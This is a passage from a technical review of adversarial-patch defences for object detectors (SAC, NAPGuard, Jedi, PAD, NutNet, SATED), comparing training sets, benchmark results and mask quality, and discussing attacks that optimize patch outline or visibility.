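Training on GAP, a small and not very varied dataset, already gives SAC most of its improvement on AdvCloak. According to Wu and colleagues, GAP's 5,617 training images contain only seven different patches, five from T-SEA and two GNAP dogs. Zheng and colleagues may have trained on more of GAP, but it had at most 23 patches once they removed AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. GAP has far fewer images and patterns than SAC's original training set, yet training on it instead raised AP on AdvCloak by 59 points.

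GAP resembles the test images much more closely than SAC's original set does. Its patches are universal, placed on people and sized according to the person, in images of 416×416 pixels. SAC's original squares were all the same size and placed at random. A segmenter trained on GAP could learn what universal patches look like, but it could also learn that a patch is usually a block in the middle of a person. The second would help it find AdvCloak on a shirt but not a patch on a wall.

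Zheng and colleagues could have separated the two by retraining SAC on its old PGD patches, placed on people and scaled to them, or by moving the AdvCloak patches away from people in the test. RADAP's comparison of training outlines was better controlled, because its developers changed only the outline in the training process.

The photographs may overlap too, because GAP and the APDE benchmark both take theirs from INRIA-Person and COCO, and INRIA-Person's test set has only 288 images. Some test photographs could have appeared in training with a different patch on the same person. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they prevented this, for GAP or for their own training set.

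APRICOT has 60 types of patch, more than GAP, but training on it lowered NAPGuard's AP by 8 to 9 points, so the number of types alone does not reliably predict how useful a training set will be. APRICOT is also much smaller than GAP, and its patches are designed to cause false detections rather than hide people. Either difference could explain the lower scores. Training on APRICOT had a mixed effect on Ad-YOLO, lowering its score on AdvCloak and raising it on AdvTshirt.

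The strongest evidence that variety helps comes from switching the training set from GAP to APDE, which raised SAC's score by another 8 points on AdvCloak and 19 on AdvTshirt. Both training sets place their patches on people, so position is a less likely explanation for this gain. But the APDE training set is also about ten times as large as GAP's. Retraining on 5,617 images drawn from all 90 types of patch would show how much of the gain is due to variety, but nobody has published that test.

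### How NAPGuard learns from seven patches

Wu and colleagues deliberately kept GAP's training set narrow, putting 18 of the 25 patches only in the test set, to measure how well a detector finds unfamiliar patches. They started from the patch-only YOLOv5 detector described above. NAPGuard is the same detector with a different training loss and an extra filtering step.

The change in the loss is based on the idea that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail, or high frequencies. A detector can learn to find noise-like patches by the contrast between this detail and the scene, but that contrast is missing in naturalistic patches because their fine detail resembles the surroundings.

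Wu and colleagues therefore sharpen the whole training image, which gives the surroundings more fine detail as well:

$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x.$$

The Laplacian $\nabla^2 x$ compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. If a pixel has the value 0.6 and its neighbours all have 0.5, the Laplacian is −0.4, and sharpening moves the pixel from 0.6 to 1.0. The detector then has to find the patch in both versions of the image and compute similar internal features for them:

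$$\min\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_d(x) + \alpha\,\mathcal L_d(G(x)) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|F(x_i) - F(G(x_i))\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal L_d$ is the ordinary detection loss and $F$ gives the network's features. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 10. The last term, the alignment loss, penalizes features that change when the image is sharpened, which discourages the detector from depending on how strongly the patch's fine detail stands out.

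At test time, a filter finds the regions with the strongest low-frequency content and blurs them slightly. The filter raised average AP on naturalistic patches only slightly, from 90.91% with the new loss alone to 91.00%.

The next table gives AP@0.5 for locating the patches themselves, which is not comparable with AP for persons.

| Attack | Patches in training | Patch-only YOLOv5 | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
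| T-SEA | 5 of 6 | 99.42 | 98.37 |
| GNAP | 2 of 9 | 68.00 | 88.27 |
| AdvPatch | None | 87.83 | 96.95 |
| TC-EGA | None | 69.51 | 94.20 |
| AdvCloak | None | 59.94 | 92.24 |
| AdvTshirt | None | 42.07 | 69.53 |
| DM-NAP | None | 54.48 | 98.66 |
| LAP (flower and cartoons) | None | 36.23 | 86.07 |

These are the best published results on held-out naturalistic patches from a defence trained on patch examples. The training set had two dog patches made by a generative adversarial network, and NAPGuard found a diffusion model's princess and anime figure patches almost every time. Wu and colleagues also trained SAC by its original recipe, on square PGD patches, and it scored 0% on T-SEA, GNAP, DM-NAP and LAP. SAC may still have marked parts of these patches, because a mask that covers a fifth of a patch fails the 50% overlap rule. They did not retrain SAC on GAP, so its score doesn't fairly measure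 what a segmenter could learn from the same images.

How well the method generalizes depends on the network. The new loss and filter together raised average AP on naturalistic patches by 38 points with YOLOv5, 16 with YOLOv3 and under 3 with a small version of YOLOv3. Wu and colleagues also chose the strength of the blur by comparing scores on the test set, so the test patches were not fully held out, though this choice changed the average by only about a tenth of a point. They don't say which images they used to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that choice could matter more.

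GAP's official difficulty levels also need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues sorted the patches into three levels by the patch-only detector's own scores, which were 94.75%, 62.87% and 27.14%, so the sorting itself guarantees that detector's decline. NAPGuard scored about 84% on the middle level and 88% on the supposedly hardest one. *SpaNN* (2025), which tests a method for recognizing attacked images, reports that the two harder levels contain 828 and 584 patched images but only 22 and 16 clean ones. With 16 clean images, one extra false alarm raises the false alarm rate by about 6 points.

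NAPGuard did far worse on naturalistic patches in the APDE benchmark. Its mask IoU was lowest on GNAP, even though its training set contained two GNAP dogs. Wu and colleagues tested on patches from earlier papers, while Zheng and colleagues made new ones against 11 detectors. NAPGuard may have learned to detect particular GNAP dogs but not others from the same generator. The metrics could also explain part of the difference. AP is calculated from boxes at every confidence level, but making a mask requires a confidence cut-off, which can discard correct boxes if it is too high.

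Even within GAP, patches from one method can differ a lot in how well they are detected. NAPGuard's AP was 99.03% for one GNAP dog patch and 68.17% for a GNAP penguin patch. When a held-out attack is represented by only one patch, as AdvTshirt is in both collections, its average could easily have been quite different with another patch.

### Fine detail or distance from the training patches

Zheng and colleagues doubt that fine detail explains why naturalistic patches are hard to find. They plotted the frequency content of patches from five attacks and saw little difference at high frequencies between the naturalistic patches and the others. Wu and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar plot of AdvPatch, GNAP and clean images. Both groups judged the curves by eye and compared only a few attacks.

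Zheng and colleagues propose instead that naturalistic patches come from a different data distribution, far from the patches on which defences usually train. They measure this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common way to compare two sets of images. A network trained to recognize objects, called Inception, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. FID summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists, and computes

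$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

If each image had only one number, the FID would be the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two sets with means 3 and 5 and standard deviations 1 and 2 would have an FID of 4 + 1 = 5.

For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID scores fit the proposal. T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch had FID scores of between 57 and 75 with one another, while the naturalistic patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, had scores of between 149 and 173 with these three. A defence trained on one of the three would plausibly recognize the other two and miss the naturalistic patches.

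The patches made against YOLOv2 are more informative, because one unnatural patch was also far from the rest. TC-EGA's repeating texture had an FID of 163 from T-SEA, compared with 63 for AdvPatch. That could explain why NAPGuard, whose training images were mostly T-SEA, did so much worse on TC-EGA than on AdvPatch, where AP was 68.44%. But GNAP made against YOLOv2 had an FID of only 90 from T-SEA, so if distance were the explanation, NAPGuard should find it fairly easily. Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this case or list NAPGuard's score on it.

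All of this evidence is correlational. The five attacks differ in texture, strength and method as well as in FID, and nobody varied FID while keeping the rest fixed. Zheng and colleagues measured FID between the test attacks, and between those attacks and clean images, but they did not measure the distance from the PGD squares in SAC's training set, which is the one relevant to explaining SAC's failures.

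It is also unclear which images the FID scores compare. Each attack produced one patch per detector, and FID needs many images in each set, so Zheng and colleagues must have used patched photographs or many versions of the patch. If they used whole photographs, some of the measured distance might come from padding around the images. In GAP, photographs with noise-like patches are padded, while those with naturalistic patches are stretched to fit, as in the original papers. Zheng and colleagues say that they followed the original papers too.

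They present the retraining experiment as further support for their explanation, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Training on naturalistic patches should help whether those patches are hard to find because their fine detail blends in or because they are far from the training set. Training only on noise-like patches and testing on naturalistic ones with altered fine detail would be more useful.

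NAPGuard's loss comes closer to a real test, since Wu and colleagues changed the fine detail and performance improved. But their experiment lacks a control. Blurring the training images or changing their colours might also have made the detector less dependent on the look of seven patches. Both explanations could be partly right, because two distributions can differ in fine detail, among other things.

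### More patches from one method

Making varied patches is slow, which limits how broad a training set can be. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method, Incremental Patch Generation. A conventional attack optimizes one patch on all the images. Incremental Patch Generation optimizes a patch on a small random sample of images, saves the result, and then continues optimizing it on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, while the conventional attack took 49 hours to produce one. The incremental patches were slightly weaker, with an average attack success rate of 0.600, compared with 0.669 for the conventional attack.

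Lee and colleagues used 50 of these patches to retrain the object detector itself, a YOLOv5 model, to recognize objects despite a patch. They did not train a segmenter or any other patch finder. The attack success rate on the training patches fell from 0.621 to 0.162. When they ran the same attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches had a success rate of 0.588.

Almost none of the protection carried over to the new patches, even though they came from the same method. But the attack had optimized these patches against the retrained detector, so this was closer to an adaptive attack than to a test on a held-out attack.

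The low rate of 0.162 is doubtful. Using the same strict version of the score, the retrained detector had an mAP of 0.755 on images with familiar patches but only 0.468 on clean validation images, and a patch should not make detection easier. The most likely explanation is that the test with familiar patches used photographs from the training set, in which case the detector had memorized the photographs as well as the patches.

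Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, directly measured how well training on one patch carries over to others. Their system only labels a whole image as patched or clean, and doesn't segment patches either. A pretrained network turns the image into features, and a simple classifier uses them to choose the label. For each of ten patches from a single earlier collection, they trained on clean images and that patch, then tested on the other nine.

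When the test used the same patch as training, the best combination was VGG16, a convolutional network, with an AdaBoost classifier, which was right on 99.3% of COCO images. On unseen patches, the best combination was a vision transformer with a linear classifier, which averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. VGG16 with the same linear classifier averaged only about 71% and 69%. Guessing would give 50% if the test sets were half clean.

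Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training patch. With the transformer on COCO, average accuracy on the other nine patches ranged from 73% to 86%. Data augmentation, such as random changes of colour and geometry, changed the result by at most two points. All ten patches come from one attack method, so accuracy dropped even on patches made the same way as the training patch. Kumar and Agarwal always trained on a single patch and did not test how accuracy changes with more.

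## Finding patch outlines without squares or patch examples

A patch can still differ from everything in a segmenter's training set, however varied that set is. Several defences instead look for a property that all patches should share, such as dense detail or a poor fit with the scene. Most also derive the outline from something more flexible than a list of squares, though some still depend on patch examples at one step.

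| Method | What marks a region as a patch | What supplies the outline | Patch examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Dense, unpredictable detail | A network trained on patch masks | Masks only |
| PAD | Contrast with the surroundings | Segment Anything Model (SAM) | None |
| NutNet | A network trained on clean images rebuilds it badly | The pattern of errors | None |
| SATED | The judgement of a vision-language model | SAM 2 | None |
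| RADAP | A trained patch segmenter | Cells of a fixed grid | Yes |
| Retrieval | Similarity to stored patches | Nothing | Yes |

### Dense detail

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, start from the observation that an optimized patch packs a lot of information into a small area. They measure this with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value $v$. A window of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and a window in which 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. In their samples, patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than natural images, although the two distributions overlapped.

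Jedi computes the entropy in a window at every position and keeps the positions above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{thr} = \mu_{clean} + (w_{tolerance} + w_{image})\,\sigma_{clean}.$$

Here $\mu_{clean}$ and $\sigma_{clean}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images from the same application. The defender chooses $w_{tolerance}$, while $w_{image}$ adapts to the current image. In an invented example where the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 1 and the two weights together are 0.8, the threshold is 5.8. A noisy patch with entropy 7 exceeds this threshold, but a smooth patch with entropy 5.5 does not.

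Natural edges also have high entropy, but they tend to leave scattered marks, which Jedi removes. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, then turns the remaining marks into a full mask. Jedi fills the masked area with surrounding colours.

The autoencoder is a learned form of shape completion, so it can have its own generalization gap. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks from simulated attacks, using images and patches that they kept out of the tests. They say the masks cover the most likely positions of patches and their potential sizes and shapes, but they don't name any particular shape. The small layer has 100 neurons, so Jedi has to compute every pixel of the mask from 100 numbers. This is enough to place a familiar compact block, but Jedi is unlikely to draw a ring or a dog accurately unless the training masks included something similar.

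Published scores don't show whether this happens. In the APDE benchmark, AP after applying Jedi was 62.98% for a square patch and between 64% and 70% for circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped ones. The scores show no sharp drop on irregular outlines, but each outline came from a different attack. A direct test would be to train the autoencoder only on square masks, then vary the patch's outline while keeping its texture fixed.

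The entropy step has a clearer weakness with naturalistic patches. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi located 87% to 93% of patches (IoU above 0.5) in three tests with conventional patches. With naturalistic patches on INRIA-Person photographs, it located only 38.80%, while local gradient smoothing located 73.11%. The amount of detail in these outdoor photographs may also have contributed to Jedi's low rate. They still report that Jedi reversed up to 76% of successful attacks with naturalistic patches, which suggests that a partial mask is often enough to stop an attack.

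### Contrast with the surroundings

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use two signs that a region came from somewhere else. One is that its content has little to do with its neighbours, which they measure with mutual information. For two adjacent windows $A$ and $B$,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often the values $a$ and $b$ occur together. Suppose each window is half black and half white. If the two always match pixel for pixel, one window tells us everything about the other and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they are unrelated, it is 0. PAD averages this value over the windows above, below, left and right. The published equations seem to omit a step here, because an independent region should have low mutual information but PAD later keeps the high values in its map. The software presumably reverses the scale.

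The other sign is image quality. A pasted patch has usually been JPEG-compressed differently from the photograph around it. PAD compresses the image again at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. When the new setting is close to the photograph's original one, the patch changes more than the photograph does.

PAD gives both maps equal weight, keeps the highest fifth of the combined values, and removes small isolated spots. It then runs SAM, a network that outlines every distinct region in an image without naming it. PAD blacks out each region if at least half of it lies in the kept area.

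The outline can therefore have any shape that SAM can draw, but a single outline can pass only if it covers less than about 40% of the image, because more than half of it must lie in the kept area, which is at most about a fifth of the image. More importantly, PAD keeps the highest fifth of values even in a clean image and relies on the later steps to discard them. If SAM outlines a person of 8,000 pixels and 4,100 of them are in the kept area, PAD blacks out the whole person. A patch with 45% of its pixels in the kept area stays completely visible.

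In digital tests, PAD performs almost as well with compression history alone as it does with mutual information added. Jing and colleagues tested it on five patches with YOLOv8n as the detector, and mAP averaged 84.0% with compression history alone, 78.6% with mutual information alone and 84.4% with both. A printed patch has no separate compression history, because the camera records it together with the rest of the scene. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this sign may be weaker for printed patches and expect mutual information to matter more there.

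### Errors in rebuilding the image

NutNet also uses an autoencoder, but for a different purpose from Jedi's. According to Zheng and colleagues, NutNet splits the image into parts and trains the autoencoder to rebuild only images that resemble its clean training images. The autoencoder should then rebuild a patch poorly, and NutNet masks the places where the rebuilt image differs from the input. This requires no assumption about the patch's outline or attack method, but it does require harmless parts of the scene to resemble the clean training images. NutNet may therefore also mask an unfamiliar wall or fabric.

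RADAP's split-and-fill step, which masks whole cells of a grid, works on small parts of the image too. If the patch covers a cell completely, the segmenter only has to find 15 of the cell's 196 pixels, or under 8%, for RADAP to mask the whole cell. But RADAP counts the pixels in each cell separately. A line one pixel wide that runs straight across the cells has only 14 pixels in each, so RADAP leaves it visible even if the segmenter finds all of it. The step removes the assumption that the patch is square, but it still relies on a segmenter trained on patches.

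### Asking a model what does not belong

Jing and colleagues introduced SATED in 2026. It finds patches with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. The prompt describes a patch as a small area that is meant to mislead a vision system and differs from the scene in content and style. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, scans the image for candidates and compares each with its surroundings. If it finds a connection, it checks again whether the region is a patch. Its answer contains an explanation, a box and a point for each patch, and an instruction for repairing the image. SAM 2 turns the boxes and points into outlines, and an image generator paints over the outlined areas.

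No part of SATED trains on patches. The written description of patches is still prior knowledge, though much more general than a set of PGD squares. The language model may also have seen some of the test patches, since they come from papers published years before the model.

Without the step that reconsiders candidates, the share of wrongly marked pixels rose only from 3.70% to 4.42% on one cartoon patch and from 1.22% to 3.25% on naturalistic patch III, so most of SATED's precision comes from the language model's initial judgement.

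In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model but rely heavily on patch examples. They paste known patches into photographs, divide each photograph into a grid, and store an embedding of every cell that touches a patch. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image's content, and similar images have similar embeddings. For a new image, the system retrieves the stored patches most similar to its cells, gives them to the model, and prompts it to decide whether the new image contains a patch.

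The system answers only yes or no, so it provides no patch outline to blank out. Its accuracy also comes mainly from the examples. In a test with the smallest patches and one of the attacked classifiers, Gemini 2.0 was right on 56.25% of 400 images without examples and 93.25% with four. Half the images were patched, so guessing would give 50%. On the APRICOT photographs, accuracy was 94% to 98% with four examples, but every photograph contains a patch, so a system that always answered yes would score 100%.

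The database contains square, round, triangular and realistic patches, and Kazoom and colleagues do not report a test that leaves out any one of these types. They acknowledge that the database has to be representative. A defender can add a newly discovered patch without retraining, which is a practical advantage over a segmenter, but this helps only after someone has identified the patch.

### Comparison with SAC on the same patches

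The APDE benchmark is the best comparison, because its creators developed none of these defences. The table shows AP@0.5 for persons, in percent.

| Test | SAC | Jedi | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over hiding attacks | 60.88 | 58.85 | 76.12 | 76.53 |
| Lowest score | 20.62 | 18.96 | 40.99 | 55.79 |
| GNAP, naturalistic dog | 73.47 | – | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP, naturalistic Pomeranian | 71.42 | – | 84.59 | 81.32 |
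| Square outline | 48.89 | 62.98 | 79.85 | 81.94 |
| Rectangular outline | 4.17 | 35.24 | 59.04 | 64.14 |
| Circular outline | 40.42 | 69.24 | 78.58 | 83.12 |
| Dog outline | 52.36 | 67.24 | 84.19 | 82.83 |
| Cartoon outline | 54.20 | 64.37 | 85.28 | 83.42 |
| Clean images | 92.70 | 87.86 | 91.41 | 89.41 |

PAD and NutNet score about 15 points higher than SAC on average. They also help against the two naturalistic attacks, where SAC's score is almost the same as with no defence.

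A more flexible outline probably explains little of this advantage. PAD and NutNet beat SAC by 31 and 33 points on the square patch, about as much as on the dog and cartoon outlines. If square completion were SAC's main problem, the gap should be smallest on the square. PAD and NutNet are better at detecting that a patch is present.

Avoiding patch examples also gives no clear advantage over a better patch-trained defence. NAPGuard, which was trained on patch examples, averages 75.94% on the same attacks, within a point of PAD and NutNet. It does worse on the diffusion model's Pomeranian patch, where it scores 74.01%, roughly 7 to 11 points below the other two.

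Jedi scores higher than SAC on all five outlines, but its average is lower. Their ranking depends on the attack, and Jedi also loses nearly 5 points on clean images.

PAD and NutNet get a perfect AP of 0.0 on all six detectors against the attack that makes a detector report people who are not there. But the photographs in that test contain no people, so masking harmless areas is not penalised, and a defence that blacked out the entire image would get the same score.

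In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. SAC was the fastest defence, and NutNet was among the faster ones. Many defences that scored below PAD on digital patches did better than it on printed ones, where PAD's masks often covered people as well as the patch. This fits the weakness of its compression sign, although the test did not isolate the cause.

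### Another test set changes the ranking

NutNet performed very differently in the tests Jing and colleagues ran for SATED. The next table gives the average mAP over their 11 patches, calculated from the published scores.

| Defence | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8n | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 67.1 | 80.7 |
| SAC | 74.3 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| Jedi | 70.9 | 67.8 | 80.9 |
| PAD | 87.0 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
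| NutNet | 69.2 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| SATED | 92.3 | 92.9 | 90.5 |

NutNet made detection worse in 22 of the 33 combinations of patch and detector, and on average it did worse than SAC on all three detectors. PAD improved on the undefended detector in all 33 combinations. In the APDE benchmark, however, NutNet had the highest average of all.

These results come from SATED's own paper, whose first two authors also wrote PAD. The developers had more reason to get good results from SATED and PAD than from NutNet, and they don't describe how they configured it. The ranking could also have changed because their photographs differ more from the clean images used to train NutNet's autoencoder.

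SATED outperforms PAD partly because it repairs the masked areas better, whereas PAD fills them with black. When Jing and colleagues filled SATED's masks with black too, its mAP on naturalistic patch III fell from 91.8% to 79.6%. PAD scored 78.7% on the same patch with YOLOv8n, the detector whose scores match this test. On patch I, SATED still led by 13 points with black filling, so it must have found the patches better there.

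### What the masks remove besides the patch

A high mAP can hide serious damage to the rest of the image. If a defence blacks out a shop window or a face, the detector may still find the person. Jing and colleagues therefore propose several measures of the masks themselves:

- False pixels are the share of all marked pixels that lie outside the patches.
- False images are the share of images in which the wrongly marked pixels number more than a tenth of the correctly marked ones.
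- Recall is the share of patches that are at least half covered, and coverage is the average share of those patches under the mask.
- IoU and precision are averages over images.

An image whose mask contains 1,000 patch pixels can have up to 100 wrong pixels without counting as a false image, which allows for slightly ragged edges. If the mask contains no patch pixels, a single wrong pixel makes the image count as false. All entries are in percent.

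| Patch and defence | False pixels | False images | Precision | IoU | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivysaur, SAC | 7.03 | 6.25 | 19.39 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 73.26 |
| Ivysaur, Jedi | 75.42 | 13.89 | 3.57 | 2.16 | 7.14 | 77.87 |
| Ivysaur, PAD | 56.86 | 88.19 | 45.73 | 38.28 | 56.49 | 92.05 |
| Ivysaur, NutNet | 69.07 | 99.65 | 41.08 | 30.90 | 65.23 | 75.12 |
| Ivysaur, SATED | 3.70 | 4.86 | 86.35 | 77.19 | 64.72 | 92.39 |
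| Flower, SAC | 3.44 | 5.90 | 57.93 | 3.26 | 4.11 | 76.02 |
| Flower, Jedi | 80.06 | 14.58 | 3.25 | 1.64 | 5.19 | 79.41 |
| Flower, PAD | 61.53 | 87.50 | 40.22 | 27.89 | 55.19 | 79.43 |
| Flower, NutNet | 63.61 | 99.65 | 44.79 | 37.74 | 85.42 | 83.15 |
| Flower, SATED | 1.35 | 1.04 | 96.57 | 83.77 | 84.82 | 86.54 |
| Patch I, SAC | 3.72 | 2.78 | 22.16 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 61.57 |
| Patch I, Jedi | 59.40 | 2.08 | 1.23 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 51.18 |
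| Patch I, PAD | 58.76 | 93.06 | 44.05 | 32.48 | 70.97 | 75.48 |
| Patch I, NutNet | 89.94 | 95.14 | 16.25 | 4.69 | 7.72 | 81.97 |
| Patch I, SATED | 0.48 | 1.04 | 98.20 | 89.70 | 81.36 | 91.95 |

More than half of what PAD and NutNet remove is harmless. NutNet found 85% of the flower patches, slightly more than SATED, but mAP on Faster R-CNN still fell from 79.7% to 72.8%. Masking so much of the scene probably lowered mAP more than removing the patch raised it.

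False positives also matter in tasks that use every pixel. In the Cityscapes test, all the defences, including SAC, found every noise patch. With the smaller patches, the network's mean IoU was 55.41% without a defence, 58.49% with SAC, 55.51% with PAD and 52.26% with NutNet. Removing the patch with PAD therefore had almost no benefit, and NutNet made the result worse. SAC's masks were far more accurate here because it had trained on similar noise, so patch examples are still useful when the attack resembles them.

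SATED has few false positives on all three patches in the table, but it misses over a third of the Ivysaur patches. Jing and colleagues don't report how long SATED takes per image, but running a vision-language model, SAM 2 and an image generator on each image is unlikely to be fast.

Some of these figures are sensitive to settings. The 2024 PAD paper measured recall in the same way on patch I and reported 31.16% for PAD, compared with 70.97% in the table, and 27.30% for Jedi, compared with 0.27%. SAC's figure is 1.33% in both papers, which suggests the images were the same. In the 2024 tests, Jing and colleagues tuned Jedi for some patches because its default settings worked less well. This may explain the difference in Jedi's figures, but not in PAD's.

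### Patches that violate the new assumptions

A defence without patch examples has no training threat model, but it still has a set of patches on which it should work. For Jedi these are patches with high entropy, and for PAD they are patches that differ from their surroundings in content or compression. The generalization gap is the extra loss from patches outside that set. PAD's and NutNet's results on GNAP and DM-NAP suggest that these two defences' assumptions cover more kinds of patch than SAC's training squares do, but they don't show that the gap is gone.

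Jedi has a low localization rate on naturalistic patches because they violate the assumption. It can also miss patches because of its two cut-offs, one for entropy and one for the autoencoder's output, which appear in the version written out in *SpaNN*. A patch just below either cut-off can be missed, much like a patch pixel with probability 0.49 in SAC. *Saliuitl* (2025), which presents a method for recovering from patch attacks, criticizes earlier defences for relying on fixed thresholds for a single characteristic such as entropy or semantic consistency.

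SATED makes the broadest assumption, but it can fail when a patch belongs in the scene. For example, a picture of a dog looks out of place floating in front of a pedestrian, but not printed on someone's T-shirt. SATED's published explanations describe patches as "digitally added" or "superimposed", and a well-printed shirt would not look that way. SATED could also mistake ordinary logos and posters for patches, because they too are small and unrelated to their surroundings. It barely changed mAP on clean images, but these mistakes may not lower mAP.

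On the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, SATED reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.25%, while SAC reached 2.17% after training on the same collection. Both final rates correspond to about three of the 138 photographs, so the two results are indistinguishable. This is encouraging for a method that was not trained on patches, but APRICOT's patches are not designed to look as if they belong in the scene.

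Using SAM for the outline also assumes that the patch has a visible edge. A circle or a cartoon figure has one, but the translucent film that Zolfi and colleagues put on a camera lens may not, because it blends into the whole picture. PAD and SATED could both fail to outline such a patch even if they detected something wrong with the image.

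## Attackers who choose patches outside the training range

Tests on unseen patches usually report an average score over a fixed list of patches. This average can understate the danger, because attackers don't have to pick patches at random. An attacker who knows which patches a segmenter trained on can look for the shape, size or appearance that it handles worst.

Suppose the list holds $K$ patches, and let $\ell_k(x)$ be the loss that patch $k$ causes on image $x$ after the defence has run. Then

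$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_k(x)\;\le\;\max_k\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_k(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_k\,\ell_k(x).$$

The left side is the average loss that a benchmark reports. The middle is the loss when the attacker uses the single most damaging patch on every image, and the right side is the loss when the attacker picks the most damaging patch for each image. Suppose three patches get past a defence on 10%, 20% and 60% of images. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who always uses the third patch succeeds on 60%. If no image is vulnerable to more than one of the patches, an attacker who picks the right patch for each image succeeds on 90%.

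A defence's average and worst-case results can differ widely even on ready-made patches that nobody optimized against it. On CenterNet, one of the detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, AP for persons averaged 69.03% with PAD and 71.04% with NutNet. Under the worst attack for each defence, it fell to 40.99% with PAD and 62.71% with NutNet. An attacker who can choose among the benchmark's patches therefore does far more damage to the system with PAD, although the two defences perform about equally well on average.

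### Choosing the outline

SAC's developers tested patches with several outlines, but each outline stayed fixed while the attack changed the pixels inside it. *Shape Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Deformable Adversarial Patch, which starts as a circle. The attack changes the patch's shape and pixels together.

Rays spread evenly around a centre point define the patch's outline. Joining the ends of neighbouring rays gives a polygon, and lengthening a ray pushes that part of the edge outwards. An ordinary mask jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge, so it gives no gradient for adjusting the shape. Chen and colleagues use a mask that changes steeply but smoothly there, so the gradient shows whether moving part of the edge would strengthen the attack. A penalty keeps the patch from growing beyond a set area.

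A polygon of this kind can have spikes and notches but not holes. A more complex version, in which a ray can cross the outline several times, allows holes. It raised the success rate on ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, by only 1 to 3.5 points.

Choosing the patch's outline helps the attacker most when the patch is small. When patches covered about 0.5% of the image, those with an optimized outline fooled an undefended ResNet-152 on 52.2% of images, while slightly larger squares and circles fooled it on 44% to 45%. When patches covered about 3% of the image, every attack succeeded on 96% to 98% of images.

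Chen and colleagues also filled the patch with plain white, so that only its shape could fool the classifier. At just under 2.5% of the image, the optimized white shapes still fooled ResNet-152 on 23.6% of images. White squares and circles covering about 3% of the image fooled it on at most 3.3% of images. Filling in the notches of the optimized shapes more than doubled their area but cut the success rate to 5.0%, so the attack's success came from the outline rather than the area.

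This could be a problem for any defence that blanks out the patch. If the segmenter finds the patch perfectly, the defence replaces it with a black region that has exactly the outline the attacker chose. We don't know how much harm this would do, because Chen and colleagues tested white shapes, not black ones, and optimized them to work without a pattern. If the effect is real, a rougher mask could be safer than a perfect one because it would cover the notches. Square completion often produces such a mask.

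The optimized outline gained little against defences. Chen and colleagues tested patches of about 2% of the image on four defences, two of them with two classifiers. The table compares the attack's success rate, in percent, with that of the best fixed-shape attack.

| Defence | Classifier | Best fixed shape | Optimized outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | ResNet-152 | 51.4 | 53.9 |
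| Local gradient smoothing | Vision transformer | 57.5 | 58.1 |
| Digital watermarking | ResNet-152 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Digital watermarking | Vision transformer | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| Derandomized smoothing | ResNet-50 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

With 1,000 test images, most of these differences could be noise. They also provide little evidence about patch segmenters, because none of the four defences learns from examples of patches, so there is no range of training shapes for an attacker to go outside. Digital watermarking, despite its name, looks for regions with an unusually strong influence on the classifier. PatchGuard and derandomized smoothing limit how much any small region can affect the classifier's answer.

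Non-square patches are outside the training range of a segmenter trained only on squares, but Chen and colleagues did not test such a segmenter. They optimized the patch's outline to fool the classifier. An attacker could similarly search for outlines that a segmenter fails to mark, which would be a harder test than the simple fixed outlines SAC has faced.

The attack also works in print, though the evidence is thin. On 50 photographs of everyday objects, printed patches with optimized outlines succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 44% and 34% for two fixed-shape attacks. The classifier misclassified 16% of the photographs even without a patch. Viewing the patch from 30° to either side lowered its success rate to 40–44%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the change in its apparent shape.

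### Choosing how visible the patch is

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed patches that people can hardly see. Their attack places the patch in an area that affects the classifier's output and has enough natural texture to hide changes. It changes the brightness of the existing pixels while keeping their basic colour. The attack penalizes visible changes instead of capping every change at the same value, so pixels can change a lot where the texture is busy.

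In one study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary PGD patch with a budget of 16/255 (about 0.06).

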